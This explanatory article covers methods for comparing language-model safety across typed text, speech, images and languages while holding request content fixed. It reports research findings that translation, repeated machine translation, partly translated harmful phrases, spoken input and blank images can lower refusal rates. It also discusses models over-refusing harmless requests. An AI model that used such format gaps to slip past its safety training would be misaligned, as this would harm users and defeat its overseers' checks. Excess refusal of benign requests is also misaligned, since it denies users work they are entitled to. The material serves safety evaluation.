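# Comparing AI safety across text, speech, images and languages with the content held fixed

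## What a comparison across input formats measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to decline requests for harmful help. Most of that training, and much of the testing that follows, uses typed English. The models now also accept speech, images and dozens of other languages, and a model that declines a request in one form sometimes answers it in another. A cross-format safety comparison gives a model the same harmful request in several forms and records whether the response changes.

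This comparison is easier to run than to interpret, because results can differ between formats even if the safety training carries over perfectly. For example, a translation can soften the request, a recording adds a speaker's voice, and a model may misread an image.

### One request in four formats

An evaluator testing a model with a request for help writing a scam letter can type the request in English or Spanish, record someone reading the English aloud, or turn the English words into an image. The original request is the seed request, each version made from it is a variant, and the form in which a variant reaches the model is its format.

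Typed text goes through the fewest processing steps. Software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model converts each token into a list of numbers. Spanish and English text are processed the same way, but the two languages differ in how much text the training data contained and how many examples it included of declining a request.

Speech can reach a model in several ways. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, distinguish cascaded systems, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript for a text-only model, from systems that work on the audio itself. A cascade discards everything about the voice and passes on the recogniser's mistakes. In a system that takes audio directly, such as the open model Qwen2.5-Omni described in *OmniScope* (2026), an encoder converts the sound into a sequence of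 tokens, and a projector maps them into the same numerical space as typed words. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) receives 25 audio tokens a second, so a ten-second reading of the scam request becomes 250 tokens, while the typed version might need a few dozen.

An image also passes through an encoder, and the model then has to read the words in the picture. The input often includes a wrapper instruction as well, a line of text telling the model to answer the question in the recording or image.

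A model can behave differently when it reads text from an image, even if the content is harmless. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), Sun, Yuan and colleagues gave seven models the same exercises as text and as images. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of school maths problems as text and 30.7% as images, while InternVL3.5-8B solved 95.3% in both formats. According to *VISTA-Bench* (2026), running the image through separate text-recognition software first does not remove the gap between formats, though large, plain type nearly closes it.

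A model can explicitly refuse the scam request or give a harmful answer, meaning a letter that a swindler could use. It can also give a harmless answer, which engages with the request but provides no usable help, such as an explanation of how to recognise such letters. Or it can respond off-topic, neither declining nor addressing the request, for example by describing the image's white background. Harmless answers are common. When Aloufi and colleagues gave Phi-4-Multimodal spoken harmful requests, it refused about 50% of those it understood, answered about 40% harmlessly and gave risky or harmful answers to about 10%. An evaluator therefore can't work out the harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that get a usable harmful answer) from the refusal rate.

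### The format effect

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same variant can draw a refusal on one run and a finished letter on the next. For seed request *i*, let *p*ᵢ(*f*) be the probability of a usable harmful answer when the request arrives in format *f*. With typed English as the reference, the format effect for that request is

*d*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(*f*) − *p*ᵢ(typed English)

provided that the content stays the same. If the spoken scam request gets a usable letter in 3 runs out of 10 and the typed one in 1 out of 10, the estimate is +20 percentage points. Over *n* seed requests the average format effect is

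*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

The same calculation works for the refusal rate or any other outcome. Format can matter even when the average difference is near zero, because speech could raise compliance on half the requests and lower it on the rest.

### What users get, and whether safety behaviour weakens

People who run these comparisons tend to ask one of two questions. The first is what users of a format actually get. If a voice assistant garbles a quarter of all requests, those errors count towards the answer, because a garbled request for a scam letter doesn't produce one. The second is whether the model becomes more likely to comply with a harmful request that it has understood when the request arrives in another format.

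An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests in each format. For simplicity, assume the model responds off topic exactly when it fails to understand a request.

| Format | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer | Off-topic | Harmful answers among understood requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed English | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 15 of 95 (15.8%) |
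| Speech | 50 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) |

Users of both formats get harmful answers equally often, but the model complies more often with the spoken requests it understands than with the typed ones it understands. Even the last column isn't quite a fair comparison, because the 75 spoken requests may be simpler or milder than the 95 typed ones. A better design uses only seed requests that the model understood in both formats.

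The questions also call for different variants. To learn what users get, an evaluator needs the accents, background noise and badly lit photographs that real users send, and has to count every response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists inputs that represent real use among the requirements for generalising from any safety test. To isolate safety behaviour, an evaluator wants clean recordings and legible images, and has to check separately that the model understood them.

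Excluding failures to understand sometimes makes little difference to the results. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and audited the Grok family for such failures. Excluding them, along with requests blocked before they reached the model, raised the unsafe-response rate from 15.4% to 16.1% in Javanese and from 22.0% to 22.3% in English. The Grok models were still, surprisingly, less safe in English.

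A model may, however, understand only part of a request. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), an AI judge marked 64.4% of 2,000 non-English responses as correct and 22.9% as partial or missing something. The sample deliberately over-represented suspect cases, and human raters agreed poorly with the automatic judges, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, a yes-or-no check could easily pass a model that understands "write a letter" but misses "scam".

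### What counts as the same content

Two variants have content equivalence when they ask for the same thing with the same detail, severity and apparent intent. Across languages, cultural meaning also matters. A variant can preserve most of these properties and still change one.

The most obvious failure is losing the action. MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, includes one about starting a car without its key. A native speaker who checked the Bengali version for Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that it asked about warming the car up. It still mentioned the car and the alarm, but no longer involved theft. Another Bengali item changed illegal drugs to medicine, so the request was still about selling something for profit but was less severe.

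An otherwise accurate translation can omit details. Suppose the English seed specifies who should receive the scam letter and what pretext it should use, but the Spanish variant is only a request for "a letter to get money out of people." The action and intent are the same, but the Spanish request is less specific, so a model could fulfill it with a letter too vague to be useful.

Changing a single verb can change a user's apparent intent. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compared "May I do X?" with "I will do X", where X was the same act. Responses to the second form were less useful, by 4.8 points when an image accompanied the text and by 4.5 points without one. The difference in safety was not statistically significant. A translator who switches between the two forms because one sounds more natural therefore changes the test.

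Cultural meaning is the hardest part to check, because a mismatch can remain even when the wording is perfect. A request for someone's US Social Security number translates cleanly into Bengali, but the number has no direct equivalent in some countries. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers review 30 translations that had top marks for quality but unusually large safety gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. The sample is small, and the researchers describe such mismatches only as a plausible contributor to the gaps.

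Adapting a translated prompt to its readers can change the content that was meant to stay fixed. Suppose the English scam letter impersonates the American tax office. A Spanish variant that substitutes Spain's tax office makes more sense to a reader in Madrid, but its details no longer match the seed. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' internal representations of literal and culturally adapted prompts. Within a language, the two kinds lay close together, and both had only weak connections to the representations involved in safety in English. This suggests that the change of language matters more than the choice between literal and adapted wording, though the evidence is correlational and gives little information about how the models would answer.

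### Why perfect equivalence is out of reach

Some formats add information that the seed request never contained. Recording the scam request gives it a voice, and every voice has an age, an accent and a mood. Part of *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respond to this added information. It includes recordings of the same question, how to use a power drill, in an adult's voice and in a child's. The right answer to the child is to tell them to fetch an adult. Human listeners recognised the child's voice in 98.5% of the clips they checked, but GPT-4o-Audio ignored it every time. A typed transcript would omit the speaker's age unless someone added "the speaker is a child".

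Text and speech can still be compared, although the spoken version always adds a particular voice to the words. Wang and colleagues found that when the harm was in the words themselves, models refused spoken requests about as often as typed ones. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of typed English requests and 92.1% of cleanly recorded ones.

Images have the same problem. In a direct test, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a blank white image to typed requests that never mentioned an image. They tested 17 open models, some with their reasoning mode both on and off, for 22 settings in total. The blank image clearly changed the models' readiness to refuse in 17 of the 22 settings, making them stricter in 10 and looser in 7. One small Qwen model went from refusing 40.0% of *harmless* requests to refusing 74.1%. A version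 of the LLaVA model went from refusing 61.8% of harmful requests to refusing 29.3%. In most settings, an ordinary photograph had much the same effect.

In all 14 settings where refusals of harmful and harmless requests both clearly changed, they rose or fell together. This is a good reason to include benign controls, which are harmless requests put through the same conversions as the harmful ones. Without them, a model that has started refusing everything looks as if it has become better at spotting harm.

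In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in terms of causal inference. Every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, meaning it changes both the factor of interest and whatever carries that factor. "The effect of speech" is therefore well defined only once the voice, speed and wrapper instruction are specified. For images, Sun and colleagues found that the choice of font alone changed accuracy by up to 38 points. An evaluator can report the effect of one specified conversion or the average effect of several.

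*RATE* (2024), a paper on models that score other models' answers, describes the same problem with rewritten text. A language model asked to change only the sentiment of a passage also altered its grammar and tone. The paper suggests checking a rewrite by undoing it with a second rewrite, which should restore the original scores if the first changed only its target.

### When two rates can be compared

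Papers usually report harmful compliance as an "attack success rate", often with a looser definition of success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which two such rates can support a claim that one system is less safe than another. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the rates estimate are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that the rates estimate those quantities accurately.

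They illustrate a failure of coherence with a drug trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. A larger sample would not make that comparison valid. They found a similar problem in a published study of two methods for getting past refusals, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% came from a single response. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time.

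Format comparisons can go wrong in this way. An evaluator might record the scam request in ten voices, count a success if any recording works, and compare the result with one typed attempt. Speech would look more dangerous than text even if each recording worked as often as the typed request. The comparison also fails if the spoken and typed requests come from different datasets, or if one rate covers all requests and the other only those the model understood. As Kaur points out, a measured harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is assumed to be attacking, and how) and the sampling, so changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

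To measure safety, a comparison needs seed requests that are mostly harmful, because answering a harmless request is not a safety failure in any format. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from another benchmark. They judged that answering would clearly break the relevant policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were fine. In MultiJail, an AI rater classed 45 of the 315 requests as benign or mostly harmless.

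The judge, the language model that labels the responses, also has to miss harmful answers and wrongly flag harmless ones at about the same rates in each format. Similar overall accuracy isn't enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers half the time and the judge labels about 80% of each system's responses correctly. For one system, it misses harmful answers more often than it flags harmless ones, and for the other it does the reverse, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. If the same thing happened with typed English and typed Spanish, the judge's errors alone would create a 14-point format effect.

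### Four rival explanations of a gap

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a fairly typical gap. It tested assistants for wearable cameras with the same query as text and as synthesised speech, and nearly all the models showed a better understanding of safety when it was text. The paper suggests that audio processing may lose information, but leaves the cause to further work. That caution seems right to me for any such result, because at least four things other than weaker safety behaviour could produce it.

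A request's content may change when it is converted to speech or translated. A synthetic voice can drop an emphasis or add an emotion, and a translation can lose the point. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation between requests in the language gap, but six of the fifty largest gaps involved severe mistranslations. Bad variants may therefore barely change an average and still account for some of the worst cases.

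The model may also have failed to understand the request. This is an alternative explanation only if the claim is about safety behaviour. If the question is what users get, it is part of the result. Failed comprehension can hide a gap between formats as well as create one, because a model that doesn't understand a request can't comply with it. This is why both formats in the invented table have 15 harmful answers.

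Judge error could also explain a gap, most obviously when the responses are in different languages. In the data of Zhang, Patel and colleagues, disagreement between AI judges correlated only weakly with the size of the language gaps (a rank correlation of about 0.10). This is evidence against judge error as the main cause, although judges that make the same errors would still agree with one another.

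Finally, a gap between formats can arise by chance, not only because the sample is small but also because models react to almost any change in wording. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not evidence of bias. The equivalent baseline for a format comparison is a paraphrase in typed English. If rewording the scam request shifts the harmful-compliance rate as much as reading it aloud does, the gap doesn't support a claim about speech.

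## Making translated versions of the same request

To compare typed English with typed Swahili, an evaluator needs two requests that differ only in language. Translation software can produce the Swahili version in seconds, and according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the data behind multilingual guard models, which screen text for harm, relies substantially on machine translation from English. It is much harder to show that the Swahili version still means the same thing.

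Psychologists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, when they began giving the same test in several countries. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines. Only five cover developing the adapted test, while three cover preconditions, four cover confirmation, and six cover administration, scoring and documentation. As with psychological tests, a translated safety test can read well and still measure something different from the original, so evaluators have to gather separate evidence that the two are equivalent.

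The evaluator first chooses seed requests that translate cleanly, then translates them. They check each translation by translating it back into English (back-translation) and by having native speakers review it. They repair or drop any translation that fails, and record every drop.

### Choosing seed requests

Some requests won't survive translation, such as those that depend on an English pun, a slang term or an American government agency.

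It takes less work to find such seeds before translating the whole set. *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)* (Dorer, 2011) describes how two teams made trial translations of a draft English questionnaire only to find problems, while the survey's designers could still change the English. The teams' comments ranged from grammar to meaning and cultural differences. A safety evaluator can do the same with two unrelated languages and rewrite any seed that both translators have trouble with. The evaluator then has to use the rewritten English as the English variant too.

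The choice of seed requests shouldn't depend on how a model answers them. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a safety test in seven African languages, includes 343 requests that people in Nigeria wrote in English. The researchers removed the ones that GPT-5.2 trivially refused and had the rest translated. This makes the test harder, but it selects requests that at least one model doesn't easily refuse in English, so the English refusal rate is likely to be unusually low. That can hide a gap between English and other languages.

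### Five ways to make a variant

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | The source text and, usually, the translation system | Meaning and tone, more so in languages the system handles badly |
| Language-model translation | The source text and the instructions to the translator | Severity and tone; some requests never get translated |
| Human translation | Meaning and intent, as the translator understands them | Wording, which varies between translators |
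| Cultural adaptation | The type of harm and the general aim | Names, institutions and amount of detail |
| Native writing | The language and, at most, the category of harm | The request itself |

Machine translation is consistent and doesn't usually refuse to translate, but it makes mistakes even in major languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) gives an example in which Google Translate turned "violence or harm" into the French for "violence or violence". Using one system for every language also isn't always possible. Akinode and colleagues used Google Translate for six languages but switched to another model for Yorùbá, because Google's output did not reliably keep the marks above and below letters that Yorùbá spelling needs.

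A general-purpose language model may write more fluently, but its safety training can make it refuse to translate harmful requests. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used Google Translate to put 440 harmful prompts into eight more languages because language models refused so often. Refusal rates vary a lot, though. When Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, asked GPT-4o to translate 300 harmful requests into Chinese, it declined only one. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a version of Llama 3 with extra training on translation refused less often than the original in every language.

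Even rare refusals by a translation model can distort a comparison, because they fall on the most sensitive items. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 as a translator on ordinary sentences and got 109 empty responses, or 0.55%, all on subjects such as drugs, explosives and manslaughter. One of the language models translated a sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish but blocked it in Czech. An evaluator who lost requests this way would test Polish and Czech on slightly different sets.

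A model that does translate a request may still tone it down. The translation prompt in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore includes an instruction to preserve the tone and harmful meaning without adding or amplifying harm. The instruction is sensible, but someone still has to check whether the model followed it.

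Human translators can keep the intent of a request where software translates it literally, but any one translator has habits and blind spots. In their guidelines for surveys that span several countries, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) recommend that two or more people translate independently and then compare versions with a reviewer. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements, and the team tests the translation before using it. They also advise translating every version from the original. If the original questionnaire is in English, for example, the Catalan version should be translated from the English, because translating from the Spanish version would carry over any mistakes in it.

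### What cultural adaptation does to the comparison

Akinode and colleagues' test shows how much the choice between faithful and adapted text matters. It includes 100 harmful requests translated faithfully from an English benchmark, the same 100 rewritten for African settings, and the 343 requests from Nigeria, which translators localised further. All three sets also exist in English. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer, with the seven African languages averaged.

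| Model and set | English | African languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, faithful translation | 3.0 | 15.0 | +12.0 |
| GPT-4o, adapted | 23.0 | 28.1 | +5.1 |
| GPT-4o, locally written | 23.6 | 26.0 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-3.2, faithful translation | 0.0 | 19.3 | +19.3 |
| DeepSeek-3.2, adapted | 12.0 | 20.3 | +8.3 |
| DeepSeek-3.2, locally written | 22.2 | 19.8 | −2.4 |

Adapting the requests made GPT-4o far more compliant even in English, where the language stayed the same, so the adapted requests must differ from the originals in something other than language. Akinode and colleagues acknowledge that the adapted requests are typically richer and "not directly equivalent to their source". An evaluator who compared the original English requests with the adapted ones in African languages would find a gap of 25 points for GPT-4o, most of which comes from the rewriting.

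In eight of the nine models with results for each language (all but GPT-5.2), the difference between English and the African languages was smaller, or more negative, for the locally written set than for the faithful translations. Some of this pattern may come from the filtering described above, and the automatic judge was less reliable in several of these languages.

Akinode and colleagues conclude that tests made only by translation underestimate the risk of deployment. This is a fair conclusion about what users encounter, since a person in Kampala is more likely to ask about a Ugandan exam than an American one. Writing requests natively can also uncover local harms that no English seed request contains. Evaluators who use adapted or locally written requests can isolate a format effect only if they also run the same requests in English.

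### Why back-translation is weak evidence

Back-translation appeals to evaluators who can't read the target language. They translate the Spanish variant back into English and compare it with the seed, often using an automatic similarity score. Zhou and colleagues used a score that measures how many characters two strings share in the same order. They explicitly say it measures string similarity, not equivalent meaning.

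Suppose the seed is "write a scam letter". If the back-translation is "write a fraudulent letter", the meaning has survived, but this similarity score is only 0.73 out of 1. If it is "write a spam letter", the score is 0.95, even though the request is now for junk mail. A single wrong word lowers a similarity score only slightly, and it may replace the word that made the request harmful.

Scores that compare meanings would catch this mistake, but they still compare two English texts. The second translation can repair an error in the first, for example by turning a garbled Spanish phrase into the sensible English one that probably lay behind it. A stiff, word-for-word translation may also translate back into nearly the original English, although no Spanish speaker would write it. And when a back-translation looks wrong, the error may have come from the second translation.

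Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, tested back-translation on records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. People who repeated the comparison between the original questions and the back-translations did not consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers who checked the actual translations found that back-translation had raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems. Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend it. For a safety test, it remains useful as a cheap first filter, especially for lost words and reversed meanings, but passing it shouldn't count as proof that a translation is accurate.

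Native speakers need to read the variant itself and check that its content matches the seed's. Software can help them decide where to look first. Akinode and colleagues gave every machine translation an automatic quality score between 0 and 1, flagged scores under 0.50 as low, and showed the flags to two translators per language, who corrected the text and logged the types of error. Even the highest-scoring translations need this review, because they can contain cultural mismatches like those in MultiJail.

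### Repairing, dropping and recording

Repairing a faulty variant is usually better than dropping it. Hawkins and colleagues had native speakers rewrite faulty translations until they matched the English prompts. If the fault is in the English seed prompt, the evaluator has to correct it and redo every translation. Evaluators should make all repairs and recheck every repaired variant before anyone sees how the tested models respond. Otherwise they may be tempted to look harder for faults in the variants that gave surprising results.

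*Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr et al., 2020) divides the records worth keeping into input, method and output. For a safety test, the input is the instructions to translators, including how to handle names and slang. The method is the people or system that did the translation and the checks that were made. The output is the final text, together with earlier versions and comments. For each dropped request, an evaluator should also record the harm category, the language in which it failed and the reason, because drops are rarely spread evenly across categories.

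### How translated text differs from natural text

A translation can be accurate and still look unlike anything a native speaker would type. It may follow English word order, use formal words or spell out things that speakers normally leave unsaid. Models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, so a model's response to a Korean translation may be partly due to the translation's odd style.

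Ifebi and colleagues isolated part of this effect. They translated 385 harmful English prompts into other languages with Google Translate. For a second version, they translated each prompt into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again. Both versions are machine translations in the same language, but the second went through three translation steps instead of one.

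The extra steps made the largest difference in mid-resource languages, those with a moderate amount of training data. For Aya-Expanse-8B in Korean, the reported attack success rate was 14% after one step and 51% after three. For Llama-3.1-8B in Hindi, it rose from 15% to 48%. These gaps of 37 and 33 points, each within a single language, are as large as many that papers attribute to differences between languages.

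These figures have a serious weakness as evidence about harm, because the study counted any response that its judge did not label a refusal as a success, even if the answer was harmless or off-topic. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the extra translation changed the phrasing in ways that weakened harm detection. It could also have made some requests so unclear that they no longer asked for anything harmful, so answering them was not a failure. To distinguish these explanations, native speakers would need to review both versions, and the judge would need to check for usable harmful content. The study also had no human-translated version, so it measured the effect of repeating machine translation but not the effect of the first translation.

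Translation also changes a request's length, and can change its token count even more. Akinode and colleagues note that Amharic's Ge'ez script breaks into far more tokens than Latin script does. They suspect this is the main reason models went off topic more often in Amharic than in Hausa, a language with similar resources. An evaluator can't equalise token counts without rewriting the request, but can report them for each language and check whether the longest variants account for the gap in results.

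### Which harms survive translation

*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether some kinds of harmful request carry over better in translation than others. Its test set, CompositeHarm, contains 140 prompts that rely on tricks of wording, such as role-play and disguised instructions, and 140 that describe a harmful situation more plainly. The translation model NLLB translated all 280 into Hindi, Assamese, Marathi, Kannada and Gujarati, and students fluent in each language checked and refined the results.

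Averaged over three models, the rate of harmful answers was 4.7% in English, 6.1% in Hindi, about 10% in Marathi and Assamese, and 21–22% in Kannada and Gujarati. Shukla and colleagues report that the rise was steepest for prompts that rely on tricks of wording and more moderate for plainer requests. In Kannada and Gujarati, Llama-3-8B often gave harmful answers to more than 45% of the wording-based prompts. This is surprising, because a clumsy translation should break a trick of wording first. Shukla and colleagues favour one possible explanation, that safety training teaches models to recognise such tricks by their English form.

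The evidence for the contrast is thin, however, because the paper describes it in words and gives no separate table of rates for the two kinds of prompt. It also says the plainer prompts contributed little to the refusal and harm rates and mostly led to hallucinated or misaligned responses. A smaller rise in harmful answers might therefore mean that the models didn't engage with those prompts.

A large share of responses were neither refusals nor harmful, which the paper also attributes to a breakdown specific to the Indian languages. Its averages don't support this, because the share is 56.0% in both English and Gujarati and 50.1% in Hindi.

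### Translating one part of a request

Translating a whole prompt changes every word at once, so it can't show which part of the request matters. Zhou and colleagues designed a comparison that can at least partly show this. They divided each harmful request into a request phrase, which states what the assistant should produce, and an operation, which states the harmful purpose. In "write a letter that tricks pensioners into sending money", the request phrase is "write a letter" and the operation is "tricks pensioners into sending money". The connecting "that" belongs to the frame.

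Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine combinations, and the frame stayed in English. To build a variant, the researchers replaced a part with a placeholder, translated that part separately with Google's system and put the translation back. Every word comes from the original or from the same translation software, because no language model rewrote anything.

The main comparison uses two variants of the same request. One has the request phrase in Spanish and the rest in English, and the other has the operation in Spanish and the rest in English. Both contain one translated span, meaning one continuous phrase. The outcome is

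difference = refusal rate (request phrase translated) − refusal rate (operation translated)

A positive number means the model refuses more often when the harmful part stays in English. Zhou and colleagues count deflections and safety warnings given in place of an answer as refusals, so their refusal rate includes more than explicit refusals.

The researchers equalised the number of translated spans after a pilot in which some variants had two on one side and one on the other. The gap in harmful answers from Gemini was 13.2 points among 53 requests with unequal counts and zero among 38 with equal counts. This was a good reason to remove the imbalance, but it doesn't prove that the extra span caused the gap, because the two groups contained different requests and the result depended on how the researchers combined repeated responses.

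The main study used 190 requests. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Refusal in English | Spanish difference | Chinese difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | +5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | +1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
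| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

The planned comparison covered Gemini and DeepSeek. Three of their four differences are about 5.3 points, which amounts to few requests. For DeepSeek in Spanish, 12 requests were refused only when the request phrase was in Spanish, 2 were refused only when the operation was in Spanish, and the other 176 had the same outcome in both versions. None of the four differences was statistically significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when a study runs several tests. The three positive differences had corrected p-values of 0.065, just above the usual limit of 0.05, but with a second judge the p-values for both Spanish differences fell below that limit.

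Zhou and colleagues added the other two models after seeing these results, so they label that part exploratory. Mistral's 13.7-point difference in Spanish remains significant after correcting for all twelve tests on the four models. Its harmful answers follow the same pattern. Mistral gave them to 11.1% of the fully English requests, 11.6% when only the request phrase was in Spanish, 22.6% when only the operation was, and 21.6% when both were. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of requests in every combination, which left little room for a difference to appear.

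The design doesn't establish that safety training depends on recognising the harmful phrase in English, because the operation is also longer than the request phrase. In Chinese, the translated operations averaged 14.3 characters and the translated request phrases 5.3 across everything the researchers built, or 14.3 and 6.1 in the 190 requests they analysed. Translating the same number of spans therefore still produces unequal amounts of foreign text, and the amount alone might lower refusals.

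Translation quality could contribute too, since the request phrases matched the original more closely after back-translation than the operations did. The three positive differences stayed positive whether the request phrase or the operation scored better, but one of the two groups was always small. They also stayed positive for Gemini among requests it could correctly restate. To separate the effect of harmful meaning from that of the amount of text, a future study would need request phrases and operations of similar length.

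### What dropping requests does to the result

Zhou and colleagues started with 300 harmful requests and analysed 190. Three language models marked the two parts of each request, and the researchers kept the 245 requests for which at least two models agreed on both parts. Another language model then checked whether each variant preserved the original intent and was readable. A request stayed in the analysis only if all nine variants passed.

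| Source category | Sampled | Parts agreed | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 45 | 28 | 0 |
| Chemical or biological | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| General harm | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Illegal activity | 48 | 42 | 40 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 25 | 20 |
| Harassment | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| Cybercrime | 48 | 40 | 39 |
| AdvBench (a separate collection) | 69 | 60 | 56 |
| Total | 300 | 245 | 190 |

The checking model, rather than translation, caused some of these losses. It decided that 24 of the 28 remaining copyright requests had lost their intent in the all-English version, but that version was identical to the original, so those rejections can only be errors. For the chemical and biological requests, the usual problem was that the checker returned no verdict. This happened on 105 variants, and 14 of the 17 requests dropped out. Running unchanged originals through the same check is an easy way to find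 such faults, and a person could then review the affected requests before anyone discards them.

Dropping a request from every language at once does keep the comparison paired. If an evaluator removed the chemical requests only from the Spanish set, the English average would include a group that models may refuse almost every time, and Spanish would look less safe for that reason alone. Removing them from both sets avoids this, but the result then describes a different population of requests. For the 300 sampled requests, the average difference would be

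difference₃₀₀ = (190/300) × difference(kept) + (110/300) × difference(dropped)

Mistral's Spanish difference was 13.7 points among the 190 kept requests. If it were zero among the 110 dropped ones, the average for all 300 would be 8.7 points, and if it were 30 points, the average would be 19.7. There is no way to tell from the kept requests which is closer. The calculation also assumes that every dropped request has acceptable variants, which may be false for those whose parts the models couldn't agree on.

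Requiring nine usable variants of each request increases the losses, since one failed variant removes the other eight. An evaluator who only wants to compare English with Spanish needs two variants, and can keep a request whose Chinese version failed. With more languages, the evaluator can use one set of requests that passed in every language, which makes all the languages comparable with each other, or a larger set for each pair of languages. Reporting both would show whether the stricter rule changes the results, but neither would cover a category like copyright, where no requests remain.

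## Making spoken versions of the same request

Unlike a translation, a recording can repeat a typed request word for word, but it can also garble a word without anyone noticing. An evaluator therefore has to check that the spoken words match the text, and decide how to handle the accent, pace and mood that any voice adds.

### From script to recording

Some typed requests have no single spoken form. One speaker may read "St." as "street" and another as "saint", and capital letters and quotation marks are silent. The evaluator should write a script with everything spelled out, such as "five thousand pounds" instead of "£5,000", and use it for both the typed and spoken versions so that their wording matches.

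Text-to-speech software can then read the script aloud cheaply, and it can use the same voice for every request. Human recordings are closer to what users send but harder to get. For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) asked 52 volunteer researchers to record harmful requests in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. The team dropped 32 recordings in which software detected no speech, for instance because a microphone had failed. Only half the volunteers let the team publish their recordings, and 61.5% were uncomfortable releasing harmful content in their own voice.

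After making the recordings, the evaluator runs them through speech recognition software, compares each transcript with its script, and has people listen. Listeners should write down what they hear before they see the script, because garbled speech sounds clearer to someone who already knows the words.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of how far a transcript departs from its script is the word error rate:

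word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the transcript replaces with another word, *D* the number it leaves out, *I* the number it adds, and *N* the number of words in the script. Before counting, the evaluator removes differences in capitals, punctuation and the way numbers are written.

A transcript of the 12-word script "Write a fake letter from the tax office asking pensioners to pay" might read "Write the fake letter from a tax office asking pensioner to pay". This replaces three words, so the error rate is 3/12, or 25%, but the request is still for a fake letter. A second transcript might leave out only "fake". Its error rate would be 1/12, or 8.3%, but the request would now read like routine work for a civil servant.

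Averaging over many requests makes this problem harder to see. If 24 out of 100 twelve-word requests each lose the one word that makes them harmful, and no other words are lost, the average error rate is only 2% (24/1,200), but almost a quarter of the requests no longer test safety. A simple remedy is to mark the words that make each request harmful before recording, then report the share of requests in which all of those words are preserved.

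A low error rate also doesn't guarantee clear audio. A speech recogniser can use context to identify a slurred word that the model under test may get wrong.

### How SpeechJBB was built and checked

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) followed most of this procedure. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts from JailbreakBench, an English test set, and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Italian with a translation model. After a native speaker checked the translations, they generated speech from them with XTTS, and a native speaker checked the recordings. They also measured word error rates and used UTMOS, software that predicts how natural listeners will find speech on a five-point scale.

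| Language | Word error rate | Predicted naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| German | 6.2% | 3.8 |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 3.5 |
| French | 7.2% | 3.4 |
| Italian | 4.1% | 3.4 |

These error rates include the recogniser's own mistakes, and it may handle Spanish better than French, so the Spanish recordings aren't necessarily three times as clear as the French ones. French also has many singular and plural forms that sound alike, so a transcript can be misspelled even when the recording is perfect. At an error rate of 7.2%, the transcript of a 12-word request would contain nearly one error on average, so the native speaker's check is essential.

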